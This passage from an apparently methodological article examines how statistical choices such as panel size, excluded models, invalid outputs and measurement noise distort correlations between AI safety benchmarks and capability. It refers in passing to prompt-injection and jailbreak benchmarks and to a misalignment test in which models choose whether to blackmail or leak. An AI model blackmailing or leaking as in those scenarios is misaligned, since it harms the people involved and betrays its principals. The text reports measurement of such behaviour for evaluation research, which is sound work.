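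Analysts can also run the formula in reverse to estimate the correlation in a wider population. Psychologists have long done this for admission tests, where grades exist only for the applicants who got in. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the formula, which they credit to Thorndike, and its two assumptions: the relationship is linear, and the scatter around the line is even. With u = 2, a correlation of 0.44 becomes 0.70 again. But if the interval around the 0.44 ran from 0.10 to 0.70, the corrected interval would run from 0.20 to 0.89. The correction also assumes that the line fitted to frontier models continues down to weak ones, which analysts cannot check using frontier models alone.

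Selecting models by something other than capability, such as including only those from the past year, can lower the correlation more than selecting by capability. Suppose that capability and safety correlate at 0.4, and that release date correlates at 0.8 with capability and 0.6 with safety. Halving the spread of capability directly would lower the 0.4 to 0.21. Halving the spread of release dates would lower it to about 0.06, by Thorndike's formula for indirect selection, because the two scores in this example correlate mostly through their shared rise over time.

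A weak correlation in a narrow panel can also come from having too few models. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports a correlation of +0.72 across 34 models between scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and GPQA Diamond. It says that frontier models from before 2025 covered too narrow a range on SWE-bench to reveal the relation. But those models' scores spanned 32 points, from 16.8 to 49.0, compared with 39 points for the later models. There were only five of the earlier models, which seems the bigger problem.

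The same paper describes the correlation as robust because it stays between +0.65 and +0.72 in three subsets. But two of these subsets each leave out only two of the 34 models, so they could hardly have given a very different result. Random draws from a fixed collection have the same limitation, because draws that include a larger share of the collection overlap more, and their correlations therefore vary less.

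### Influential models

A single model far from the others can widen the range enough to produce a correlation by itself. If nine models have capability scores of 70, 75 or 80 and safety scores of 60, 70 or 80, with one model for each combination, the correlation between the scores is zero. Adding a very weak model with a capability score of 30 and a safety score of 20 raises the Pearson correlation to 0.85.

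The numerator of the Pearson formula multiplies each model's difference from the average capability score by its difference from the average safety score, then adds up the products. With the weak model included, the averages are 70.5 for capability and 65 for safety, so the weak model's product is (−40.5) × (−45) = 1,822.5, which is 90% of the ten-model total of 2,025. Spearman's ρ uses ranks instead of scores, which limits how far any model can be from the rest, but adding the weak model still raises ρ from 0 to 0.29.

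The usual check is leave-one-model-out analysis, in which the analyst deletes each model in turn, recomputes the correlation and reports the range. In this example, the correlation stays between 0.85 and 0.90 when any of the nine ordinary models is deleted, but falls to zero when the weak one is deleted. This doesn't mean the weak model's result is an error. The data support the claim that a very weak model scored badly on safety, but provide no evidence of a relation among the other nine.

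Deleting one model at a time can hide how much a correlation depends on a pair of similar models. With a second weak model identical to the first, the correlation is 0.91, and deleting either one lowers it only to 0.85 because the other remains. Two sizes of one developer's old model could easily score this similarly, so analysts also leave out whole model families.

Wang and colleagues recalculated the correlations leaving out one developer at a time, and the effect differed a lot between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation between R-Judge specificity and InjecAgent was +0.30 overall, but ranged from +0.03 to +0.48 depending on which developer they left out. The correlation between InjecAgent and AgentHarm was −0.33 overall and stayed between −0.51 and −0.23, so its sign does not depend on any one developer.

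Influential models need not share a developer either. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed a general method for finding the few observations whose removal reverses a result. It works in four steps:

1. Give every observation a weight of 1, so that deleting it means setting the weight to 0.
2. Calculate how fast the result changes as each weight changes. This is the observation's influence score.
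3. Sort the observations by influence and add up the largest scores in the chosen direction until they predict a reversal.
4. Delete those observations and run the original analysis again to see whether the result really reverses.

In a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households, access to loans appeared to reduce business profit by $4.55 every two weeks, with a standard error of $5.88. Removing one household changed the estimate to a gain of $0.40. Removing 15 changed it to a statistically significant gain of $7.03, with a standard error of $2.55. The original estimate was already indistinguishable from zero, so the change of sign after removing one household is less surprising than the significant gain after removing 15.

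Standard errors do not measure this kind of sensitivity. They shrink as the sample grows, but the effect of deleting the most influential 1% of the observations does not, because 1% of a larger sample is more observations. This sensitivity depends mainly on how large the result is relative to the noise in the data. Broderick and colleagues found it even in simulated data with no outliers and a correct model.

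The shortcut in steps 2 and 3 exists because trying every subset is usually impossible. Checking every way to delete four observations from 400 would take over a billion analyses. Model panels are small enough not to need the shortcut. A panel of 26 has 83,681 ways to delete between one and five models, and a computer can quickly recompute the correlation for all of them. An exhaustive search also works for Spearman's ρ, even though ranks jump rather than change smoothly. It also avoids the shortcut's approximation, which is accurate only when the deleted share is small, because deleting even one model removes about 4% of a panel this size.

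The scores that go into a correlation can be sensitive in the same way. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), deleting two user votes, 0.003% of the total, changed the top model on Chatbot Arena from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the user had preferred a much weaker model to the version that then took first place. A swap between two nearly tied models would barely affect a correlation across models that vary widely in ability, but it would matter more if all the models were close competitors.

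Deletion tests show how much a correlation depends on particular models in the panel. If removing two models reverses the sign, readers should know which two. A correlation that barely changes is easier to overrate. In Wang and colleagues' enlarged panel, the correlation of +0.34 between capability and jailbreak safety stays between +0.30 and +0.39 when any one of the 41 models is left out, but the bootstrap interval is about six times as wide as that range. Deletion tests also can't include models that nobody ran, so a stable result provides little evidence about next year's models or those from a developer missing from the panel.

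### Missing and invalid results

Models can drop out of a comparison, wholly or partly, because a test fails to produce a usable result, as well as because researchers leave them out. On InjecAgent, the share of outputs that Wang and colleagues could score ranged from 38.7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 100% for o3-mini. Across 21 models, this share correlated at +0.55 with capability, so weaker models tended to have more unscorable outputs.

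Their main InjecAgent score ignores invalid outputs. To see how much that matters, they also calculated two extremes, counting every invalid output as a successful attack or as safe. Llama 3.1 8B gave 116 valid outputs out of 300 and resisted the attack in 37 of them:

- Ignoring invalid outputs: 37/116 = 31.9%
- Counting them as attacks: 37/300 = 12.3%
- Counting them as safe: (37 + 184)/300 = 73.7%

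o3-mini scores 87.3% in all three cases. An invalid output may come from a model that is unable to follow the attacker's instructions. This is safe in a sense, but it would be odd to reward a model for it.

The way invalid outputs are counted strongly affects the correlation between safety and capability. For the 18 models whose GPQA scores Wang and colleagues list, InjecAgent safety correlates with GPQA at +0.30 if invalid outputs are ignored, +0.23 if they all count as safe and +0.56 if they all count as attacks. Each model's safety score must lie between its all-safe and all-attack scores, but the correlation can fall outside +0.23 to +0.56 because models may produce invalid outputs for different reasons. Counting invalid outputs as attacks for the nine models with the lowest GPQA scores and as safe for the other nine gives +0.61, while the opposite assignment gives −0.05.

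Wang and colleagues' capability-adjusted correlations were less sensitive to how they handled invalid outputs. InjecAgent's adjusted correlation with misalignment safety was +0.28 when they ignored invalid outputs, +0.26 when they counted them as safe and +0.40 when they counted them as attacks. Its adjusted correlations with task success and jailbreak safety were also positive in all three cases.

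Whole models can be missing for similar reasons. Wang and colleagues required at least 90% valid answers on R-Judge, which excluded Qwen3-32B from the original panel. In the later expansion, it also excluded GPT-5, a strong model that gave valid answers on only 20.1% of the records. The rule does not depend on whether the answers are safe, but it can still change the correlation if the excluded models differ from the others.

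Pfaffel and colleagues treat range restriction as a missing-data problem, and their distinction between kinds of missing data applies to safety scores. If the chance that a safety score is missing depends only on capability, which is known for every model, analysts can estimate the missing scores from models of similar capability. If that chance depends on the safety score itself, as it would if developers withheld bad results, analysts cannot tell from the remaining scores how large the distortion is.

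When analysts don't know why a score is missing, they can try every possible value. Command-R and Qwen 2.5 7B had no usable AgentHarm result, so Wang and colleagues gave the two models every combination of safety scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The capability-adjusted correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety was +0.72 without the two models and stayed between +0.46 and +0.78 with them. But when both models were given a safety score of 0.90, the interval from resampling developers included zero, running from −0.22 to +0.90.

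## How much chance variation a small panel leaves

Even if every model gave a valid result on every test, the scores contained no noise and no two models were related, the correlation would still depend on which models happened to be in the panel. This is called sampling error, and statisticians have formulas for its size.

### Intervals for a single correlation

A correlation cannot go above +1 or below −1, so estimates of a strong correlation bunch up against the limit, and an interval around one should not extend equally far in both directions. The statistician Ronald Fisher dealt with this by converting r to a scale without limits:

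z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

On this scale, a Pearson correlation has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), whatever its true value. Spearman correlations vary a little more. For these, Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, proposed

standard error = √((1 + ρ²/2) / (n − 3))

For TruthfulQA, which had a correlation of 0.812 with capability across 26 chat models, the calculation is:

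- z = ½ ln(1.812/0.188) = 1.133
- standard error = √((1 + 0.330)/23) = 0.240
- 95% interval for z = 1.133 ± 1.96 × 0.240, or 0.662 to 1.604
- converted back with r = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1): 0.58 to 0.92

The table applies the same formula to other correlations that Ren and colleagues published without intervals.

| Benchmark (26 chat models) | Correlation with capability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
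| TruthfulQA | 0.81 | 0.58 to 0.92 |
| RuLES, basic part | 0.42 | 0.02 to 0.70 |
| ETHICS, deontology part | 0.39 | −0.01 to 0.68 |
| Human jailbreaks | −0.31 | −0.63 to 0.09 |
| Sycophancy | −0.67 | −0.85 to −0.34 |

TruthfulQA's correlation is clearly above 0.40, the level below which Ren and colleagues call a correlation low. The correlations for RuLES and the deontology test fall on opposite sides of 0.40, but their intervals are almost the same, and neither can be confidently placed above or below it. With 26 models, the same is true of any correlation between about 0.02 and 0.70. That range includes the correlations for the bias tests CrowS-Pairs (0.29) and Discrim-Eval (0.33), which Ren and colleagues describe as not strongly correlated with capability.

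A larger panel helps, but slowly. The next table gives the interval around three observed Spearman correlations.

| Models | Observed 0 | Observed 0.4 | Observed 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.63 to 0.63 | −0.33 to 0.83 | 0.24 to 0.96 |
| 20 | −0.44 to 0.44 | −0.07 to 0.72 | 0.50 to 0.93 |
| 40 | −0.31 to 0.31 | 0.09 to 0.64 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| 103 | −0.19 to 0.19 | 0.22 to 0.56 | 0.70 to 0.87 |

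Estimating a correlation with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 100 models if the true correlation is near zero, about 80 if it is 0.4, and about 20 if it is 0.8. Small panels are therefore much better for confirming that a benchmark closely follows capability than for showing that it doesn't. Real panels need more models than these figures suggest, because many of their models share a developer or a base model.

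### Comparing two correlations on the same models

Researchers often care more about the difference between two correlations than about a single correlation. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI agents that operate smartphones, using 700 moments at which an agent's next action could cross a safety boundary, such as approving a payment without asking the user. The agent could take the safe action, take the unsafe one, or do neither, for example by tapping somewhere irrelevant.

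An agent that takes no relevant action does no harm, but that isn't evidence of good judgment, so Tang and colleagues calculated two scores. The relevant action score is the share of moments at which the agent did anything relevant, safe or unsafe. The conditional safety score is the share of those relevant actions that were safe. Success on ordinary phone tasks had a Pearson correlation of 0.906 with relevant action and 0.239 with conditional safety. The researchers stress that the first correlation is not a safety result, and they take the second as evidence that general ability doesn't reliably predict safe choices.

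With eight models, the 95% intervals for the correlations are very wide, running from 0.56 to 0.98 for relevant action and from −0.56 to 0.81 for conditional safety. The second interval is consistent with anything from a fairly strong negative correlation to a strong positive one.

The gap between the two correlations may be more than chance even though their intervals overlap. For two equally precise and independent estimates, a gap of 2.8 standard errors of a single estimate is significant at the 5% level, but the intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.9. The two correlations here aren't independent, because they share the same eight models and capability scores. An unusual panel may therefore push both in the same direction, and that shared error cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

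Checking which correlation is significant on its own is also a poor way to compare them. In *cocor*, a paper introducing software for comparing correlations, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015) call this a fallacy. García‐Pérez (2024) points out in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?* that with 120 observations, a correlation of 0.180 is significant and one of 0.179 is not.

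The comparison needs a test of the gap itself, and García‐Pérez gives formulas for ten of them. One, by Steiger, converts both correlations to Fisher's scale and divides their difference by its standard error:

test statistic = (z₁ − z₂) × √((n − 3) / (2 − 2c))

Here c estimates how strongly the errors in the two correlations are related. If r̄ is the average of the two correlations and r₁₂ is the correlation between the two scores,

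c = [r₁₂(1 − 2r̄²) − ½r̄²(1 − 2r̄² − r₁₂²)] / (1 − r̄²)²

Tang and colleagues publish every model's scores, which give r₁₂ = 0.51. The resulting c is 0.36 and the test statistic is 2.49, so a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 1.3% of the time if the true correlations were equal (p = 0.013). A similar test by Meng, Rosenthal and Rubin gives p = 0.018. The correlations therefore differ significantly at the 5% level on both tests, even though their intervals overlap.

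But the result depends on one model, AutoGLM 9B, which was by far the weakest agent. It succeeded on 26.7% of ordinary tasks, while no other agent fell below 47%. It did something relevant at only 28.5% of the risky moments, but two thirds of those actions were safe, a rate near the middle of the eight models. Without AutoGLM, the correlations are 0.79 for relevant action and 0.71 for conditional safety, and the difference is no longer significant by Steiger's test (p = 0.58). Rank correlations for all eight models are also closer together, at 0.83 and 0.61.

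The published scores are still good evidence that a capable agent can make unsafe choices. MobileAgent 3.5 came fourth on ordinary tasks, but only 31% of its relevant actions were safe. The scores are poor evidence that ability and safe choices are only weakly related across phone agents in general. The low p-values are little reassurance, because both tests assume roughly normal data and García‐Pérez simulated panels of 20 to 200, not eight. In those simulations, five of the ten tests had unreliable error rates even with normal data, and each of the other five had them with at least one kind of non-normal data.

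Whether two benchmarks' correlations with capability differ significantly can depend on how strongly the benchmarks correlate with each other. Suppose the benchmarks have Pearson correlations of 0.7 and 0.4 with capability across 26 models. Steiger's test gives p = 0.12 if they correlate at 0.2 with each other, but p = 0.004 if they correlate at 0.8. Readers can't run this test if a paper publishes only each benchmark's correlation with capability, but they could if it also published the models' scores.

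Wang and colleagues had the models' scores, so they could bootstrap the gap between two correlations directly. After adjustment for capability, AgentHarm safety correlated at +0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks and at +0.13 with misalignment safety, a gap of 0.59 with an interval from 0.07 to 1.10. When they resampled whole developers, the lower end fell to zero, so chance can't be fully ruled out even for a gap this wide.

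### What a nonsignificant correlation leaves open

A study's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant correlation when one exists. Wang and colleagues calculated that a study of 18 models has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.62. For a true correlation of 0.4, the chance is only about 35%. MRC CBU's *Table of sample sizes required for tests* includes a rule of thumb that 8/r² observations give at least 80% power, where r is the true correlation. By this rule, a study needs 50 models for a correlation of 0.4 and 200 for 0.2.

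Low power also makes significant results misleading. With 18 models, a correlation has to be at least about 0.47 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.4, every significant positive estimate is therefore too high, and estimates closer to 0.4 are reported as null results.

A nonsignificant correlation is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is independent of capability. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation between task success and any of their three main safety benchmarks. But the interval for InjecAgent, calculated by resampling developers, ran from −0.28 to +0.62, and they write that the result "does not establish discriminant validity", meaning it doesn't show that the benchmarks measure something separate from task success.

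To support a claim of independence, researchers need an equivalence test, which assumes a meaningful correlation unless the data rule it out. They first choose the largest correlation they would ignore, ideally before seeing the data. They then test whether the correlation is below that limit and above its negative, by checking that the whole 90% confidence interval falls between the two. The interval is 90% and not 95% because each of the two one-sided tests has a 5% error rate.

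If the 90% interval must lie between −0.4 and +0.4, a panel of 18 models cannot pass even when the observed correlation is exactly zero. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.02 between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety, with a 90% interval from −0.38 to +0.42. This is enough to discredit the strong trade-off that the first seven models suggested, but not to show that the two scores are nearly unrelated. PropensityBench describes capability as "largely decoupled" from safety based on a correlation of about 0.10, which would pass only if it came from at least 29 models.

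Passing reliably takes more models still. If the true correlation is exactly zero, an 80% chance of passing requires:

- 51 models for limits of ±0.4
- 93 models for limits of ±0.3
- 212 models for limits of ±0.2

Choosing the limits takes judgment, since a correlation of 0.3 might be unimportant for one use of a benchmark and a serious problem for another. But a researcher who claims independence without stating any limits has not said how much correlation the data rule out.

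### Picking the most extreme results

The intervals given so far apply to a benchmark chosen in advance. If researchers calculate dozens of correlations and then discuss the highest and lowest, those tend to be exaggerated, for the same reason that striking early correlations tend to shrink as a panel grows.

Suppose that 50 safety benchmarks all have a true correlation of 0.4 with capability. In a panel of 26 models, with independent errors, the highest observed correlation would be about 0.72 on average and the lowest about −0.06. A researcher could easily conclude that one benchmark measures capability and another doesn't, even though they are equally related to it. Real benchmarks tested on the same models share some of their errors, which usually narrows this spread but can shift all the observed correlations up or down together.

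Chance can't explain most of the variation that Ren and colleagues found. Their correlations for chat models run from −0.89 for WMDP, a test of weapons-related knowledge where knowing less counts as safer, to above 0.8 for several other benchmarks. When true correlations differ this much, chance exaggerates the extremes only slightly. This exaggeration matters more when researchers choose among similar results.

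For example, Ren and colleagues split HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, into six categories and tested them in four ways: directly, with human-written jailbreaks and with two automated attacks. Among chat models, misinformation had the most negative correlation with capability in all four tests, reaching −0.57 under one of the attacks. Because these four results come from the same models and the same requests, they are much weaker evidence than four separate studies would be that more capable models are especially willing to write misinformation. Among base models, misinformation was never the most negative category, though chat training may have caused a real difference.

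If we tested 50 benchmarks unrelated to capability at the 5% level, we would expect two or three to show a significant correlation by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests. In a panel of 26 models, this raises the correlation needed for significance from about 0.39 to about 0.60. The correction protects against false discoveries but further reduces the already low power to detect real correlations.

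A less wasteful method accounts for the overlap between tests. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ranked 15 models on nine measures of persuasiveness. They then grouped the eight most reliable measures in 18 ways, looking for features that would explain why some measures agreed. Grouping by type of task, topic or what the persuaded party gives up seemed to explain the agreement, with p-values from 0.021 to 0.037.

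Dementaviciute and colleagues then shuffled the methods' labels many times, applying each shuffle to all 18 groupings at once to see how strong the best grouping would look by chance. The three p-values rose to between 0.23 and 0.39. They therefore call the patterns indicative. That seems right, because a real difference between groups would be hard to detect with only eight methods.

### Whether a fixed list of models has sampling error

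Some researchers would object to putting these intervals around a correlation. Wang and colleagues describe their correlations between benchmarks, and between benchmarks and capability, as "fixed-roster descriptions" and not as tests about a population. On this view, the correlation across 18 particular models is a fact about those models, which nobody drew at random from a larger collection. A developer choosing one of the 18 needs to know how the benchmarks rank those models, and if the scores are exact, the correlation needs no interval.

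This is correct for that decision, but people usually want a safety–capability correlation to tell them about other models too. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to work on problems that do not correlate with capability, and that advice relies on a prediction about models that did not yet exist. Their evidence for the prediction comes from 26 chat models, and a different 26 could have given different correlations. The same applies to any claim that a benchmark measures capability, since the benchmark will be used on other models.

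For a claim about future models, the intervals are best read as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty. They cover chance variation in which models were in the panel, but not changes in how developers train models. Defenders of the fixed-list view can object that the formulas assume random draws, and that next year's models are not a random draw from any population that includes last year's. The intervals are still worth reporting, because this objection is a reason to think they are too narrow.

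Dementaviciute and colleagues report intervals of both kinds. The average correlation between their eight reliable methods was 0.25, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.50 when they allowed for the choice of models. For the five models they accessed through the developers' servers, the average was 0.00, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.19. The second interval is narrower, despite covering a third as many models, because the researchers resampled test items and kept the models fixed. It measures how much the result might change if the same five models faced different questions, not how well the methods would agree on five other models.

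A claim can also be about a fixed list of existing models when the panel covers only some of them. If researchers randomly choose 26 of the 40 models on the market, the standard error for the correlation across all 40 is about √(1 − 26/40) = 0.59 times the usual one. Testing all 40 reduces the standard error to zero, but only for a claim about those 40.

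## How noise in the scores biases the correlation

Each safety or capability score is an estimate, because a model would score somewhat differently on different questions or on the same questions worded differently. If the errors in the two scores are unrelated, they bias the measured correlation toward zero, and testing more models, even every model on the market, does not remove this bias. If the two scores share errors, the measured correlation can be too high.

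### How unrelated errors weaken a correlation

Suppose that each observed score is a true score plus an error:

- capability: X = T + e
- safety: Y = U + f

The true score is the average a model would get over endless versions of the test. The errors average zero and are unrelated to the true scores and to each other. They therefore add nothing to the covariance of the two scores, which stays at cov(T, U), but they do add to each variance. A score's reliability R is the share of its variance between models that is real:

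R_X = var(T) / (var(T) + var(e))

Dividing the covariance by the inflated standard deviations gives

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R_X × R_Y)

Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. With a true correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.96 for capability and 0.70 for safety:

0.6 × √(0.96 × 0.70) = 0.6 × 0.82 ≈ 0.49

The formula is exact for Pearson correlations across an unlimited number of models and approximate for rank correlations. It also implies that a measure's observed correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability (*From Prompts to Constructs*, 2025). For a reliability of 0.70, the limit is 0.84, though the correlation in a small panel of models can exceed it by chance.

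The slope of a line that predicts safety from capability shrinks too, but only because of noise in capability:

observed slope = cov(T, U) / var(X) = true slope × R_X

In the example, noise shrinks the slope by 4% and the correlation by 18%. Noise in the safety scores makes the slope less precise without biasing it.

Attenuation can make a benchmark look independent of capability. If its true correlation with capability is 0.7 but its reliability is only 0.30, the observed correlation is about 0.38, which *Safetywashing* would call low. A benchmark designer could get the same effect by asking fewer questions. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a test k times as long as the original:

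R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

If a 200-question test has a reliability of 0.96, a ten-question version would have a reliability of about 0.55. A true correlation of 0.55 with capability would show up as 0.53 on the long test and 0.40 on the short one. Readers can't tell a noisy benchmark from one that is independent of capability unless its designers report how noisy it is, and few do. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

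### How reliable the scores are

Analysts usually estimate reliability from one set of results by splitting the questions into random halves, scoring every model on each half, and correlating the two sets of scores. Because each half has only half the questions, they then apply the Spearman–Brown formula with k = 2 to estimate the reliability of the full test. Wang and colleagues averaged over 50 random splits for most of their tests, using only the questions that every model had completed.

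| Score | Models | Questions or tasks | Correlation between halves | Reliability of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity | 21 | 570 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| R-Judge F1 | 21 | 570 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| InjecAgent | 22 | 300 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| AgentHarm | 19 | 44 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Jailbreak test | 42 | 20 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| MMLU | 46 | 356 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| GPQA | 45 | 164 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
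| Misalignment test | 22 | 2 scenarios | 0.54 | 0.70 |

The choice of questions is a minor problem for all but the last test. If two scores each have a reliability of 0.96, their observed correlation will be about 96% of the true one. This attenuation can't explain why R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety correlated at only +0.02, because it would have reduced a strong true correlation only slightly.

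The reliability of the misalignment test is less clear because its halves are not random. One half contains the blackmail decisions and the other contains the leaking decisions. Each model made 100 decisions in total, so the standard error of its score is at most 5 points, while the standard deviation of scores across models is 26 points. On those figures alone, the reliability would be at least 1 − (5/26)² ≈ 0.96.

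The test measures fairly precisely how each model behaves in the blackmail and leaking scenarios, but behavior in one is a mediocre guide to behavior in the other. The relevant reliability is 0.96 for a claim about these two scenarios as tested, but closer to 0.70 for a claim about misalignment in general, because two scenarios are a very small sample of the situations that matter. A true correlation of 0.6 with capability would appear as about 0.58 in the first case and 0.49 in the second.

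Reliability also depends on the panel. If the true scores are half as spread out and the noise stays the same, a reliability of 0.96 falls to

(0.25 × 0.96) / (0.25 × 0.96 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86

and one of 0.70 falls to 0.37. A panel of frontier models may therefore weaken a correlation twice, once by restricting the range of capability and again by making both scores less reliable. Reliabilities from a mixed panel would understate the second effect.

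### Problems that more questions do not fix

Splitting the questions in half only detects errors that vary from question to question. These include most of the randomness in a model's individual answers, but not anything that shifts its whole score in a particular run, such as an unannounced change by the company hosting the model. Wang and colleagues ran each model once per benchmark, so they could not measure such shifts. They also have no reliability estimate for τ²-bench, where the simulated customer adds further randomness.

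Some disagreement between runs is unavoidable. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that models' scores in two independent runs correlate at less than 1 when tasks have several legitimate answers and responses are scored by an exact match to one reference answer drawn at random. The proof doesn't establish how much less, and the gap should shrink as the number of questions grows.

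The wording and layout of the prompt can matter more. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, gave 15 small open models the same 2,365 school science questions with four wordings of the instructions and four orders of the answer options. They ran the test both without solved examples in the prompt and with two. Llama-3.2-3B scored 3.8 percentage points higher than Qwen2-1.5B without the examples but 16.6 points lower with them.

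Across four benchmarks and 270 pairwise model comparisons, the winner reversed in this way 16 times, and Llama-3.2-3B was involved in 15 of those reversals. On the science questions, its problem disappeared when Li and Ni presented the examples as earlier turns of the conversation. Its accuracy varied by 52 points across the 32 prompts, compared with 1.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B. Such uneven noise is a problem for a small panel, because one badly misplaced model can change the correlation considerably. A split-half check would not detect this noise, because both halves use the same prompt.

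Desai and colleagues dropped eight benchmarks as unreliable, including four whose model rankings seemed to depend on the format of the answers. One of these four, bAbI, told models to respond with a single word, although 52 of its 1,000 questions asked for a two-step route, such as "west north". Forty-seven of the 53 models scored zero on all 52 of these questions.

A score can also be highly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. MMLU and GPQA have reliabilities of 0.96 and 0.97 as tests of knowledge, but they don't test planning or tool use, and more questions would only measure the same knowledge more precisely. On AgentHarm, a model may get a high safety score because it lacks a skill that the capability score leaves out. Wang and colleagues piloted a tool-use test, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, but found that it rewarded strict syntax.

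### When two scores share errors

The attenuation formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. If they correlate at r_e, the observed correlation gains a second term:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R_X × R_Y) + r_e × √((1 − R_X)(1 − R_Y))

If the measurement errors for two unrelated traits correlate at 0.5, the traits would appear to correlate at 0.15 when both measures have a reliability of 0.70, but at only 0.02 when both have a reliability of 0.96.

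Shared errors can come from similar prompts. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks use structured response formats such as JSON, which can themselves be difficult for a model. If a safety test and a capability test both require a structured format, a model that is bad at formatting loses points on both.

Correlated errors can also come from calculating both scores from the same run. Li and Ni studied two measures of how hard an image is for a neural network to learn, and found that the measures' errors correlated at 0.28 when both came from the same training run. In a simulation with a true correlation of 0.7, errors that correlated at 0.3 raised the estimate by 0.15 after the usual correction for noise. Taking the two measures from different runs removes this bias. Safety and capability scores usually come from separate runs, but two safety scores calculated from the same answers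 do not.

An AI judge shared by two benchmarks is harder to deal with. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often if they share a developer or base architecture, or if both are accurate. A judge might therefore overlook mistakes it would make itself and favor models related to it. Because this bias would affect every question, it would count as part of the true score, and split-half reliability would remain high.

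Wang and colleagues could test whether a shared judge explained their strongest adjusted correlation, the +0.72 between AgentHarm safety and resistance to jailbreaks, because OpenAI models had graded both tests. When the researchers replaced the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate judged by Google's Gemini, the correlation fell only to +0.67. The shared judge is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, although refusing a task is not quite the same as failing to complete it.

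Desai and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on shared judging. They tested whether benchmarks rank models similarly because they measure the same concept or because they use the same scoring format. For this part of their audit, they used the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They regressed the correlation between each pair of benchmarks on whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format.

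| How formats were divided | Coefficient for shared format | Coefficient for shared concept |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, exact match or AI judge | 0.275 (p < 0.0001) | 0.138 (p = 0.003) |
| AI judge or anything else | 0.526 (p < 0.0001) | −0.058 (p = 0.998) |

Shared use of AI judges thus predicted similar rankings much better than measuring the same concept did. The similarity did not necessarily come from one biased judge, since several benchmarks had their own specialized judges. For four others, Desai and colleagues replaced the default judge, Qwen3-30B, with Llama-3.3-70B, and the gap between the two coefficients stayed at 0.58.

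The effects of format and concept are also hard to separate in this comparison. The audit lists no reasoning or comprehension tests among its AI-judged benchmarks, so AI judging coincides almost entirely with testing refusal. Reasoning and comprehension tests rank models similarly despite counting as different concepts, which lowers the coefficient for concept and raises the one for format. Much of the apparent effect of judging could be the difference between refusing harmful requests and answering questions correctly.

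The multiple-choice part of SG-Bench is an exception because it tests refusal without a judge. It ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests. But picking the safer of two answers is also a different task from refusing a request, so even this result is weak evidence that judges make errors.

The audit's results on social bias show more clearly that the way a benchmark poses and scores its questions can matter more than its stated subject. If benchmarks measured racial and gender bias separately, gender scores from two benchmarks should correlate more strongly than the gender and race scores from one benchmark. Desai and colleagues found the reverse, with an average difference of 0.72 between the two kinds of correlation. Question format may affect safety–capability correlations too. The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA has the same format as MMLU,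 which could explain some of TruthfulQA's strong correlation with capability.

### Correcting for noise

In 1904 Charles Spearman, who also gave his name to the rank correlation, proposed reversing attenuation by dividing by the same factor:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(R_X × R_Y)

This correction turns 0.49 back into 0.60 if the reliabilities are 0.96 and 0.70. But analysts have to estimate the reliabilities, and an estimate that is too low makes the correction too large. Some estimates are zero or negative, in which case the formula gives no meaningful result.

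Li and Ni correlated their two measures of image difficulty within each of 100 classes of about 500 images, averaging each measure over two training runs. In 70 of the classes, Spearman's formula gave an impossible correlation, above 1 or below −1.

They also prove that the formula has an infinite mean squared error under fairly general conditions, even if the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate runs. The squared correction contains 1/R̂, where R̂ is an estimated reliability. If R̂ can fall anywhere just above zero with a probability density of at least c, the average of 1/R̂ includes

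∫₀^δ (c/t) dt = ∞

for any small δ. Very small estimates are rare enough to ignore when there are many observations or the true reliability is high, but not when a small panel meets a noisy test. Cutting impossible values back to ±1 keeps the error finite but leaves many estimates at the extremes.

Li and Ni propose a more cautious rule:

1. Measure each unit several times, and test whether each score's reliability is significantly above zero, by default at the 10% level.
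2. If either score fails, report the uncorrected correlation and say that no correction was possible.
3. If both pass, divide by the upper confidence bounds of the reliabilities instead of the estimates, so that any mistake is more likely to leave the correction too small.
4. Cut the result back to ±1 if necessary.

The table shows the mean squared error in their simulations when the true correlation is 0.4, each unit is measured three times, and each averaged score has a reliability of only 0.2.

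| Units | No correction | Spearman's formula, cut to ±1 | Li and Ni's rule | How often the rule declined to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 94% |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 87% |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 75% |
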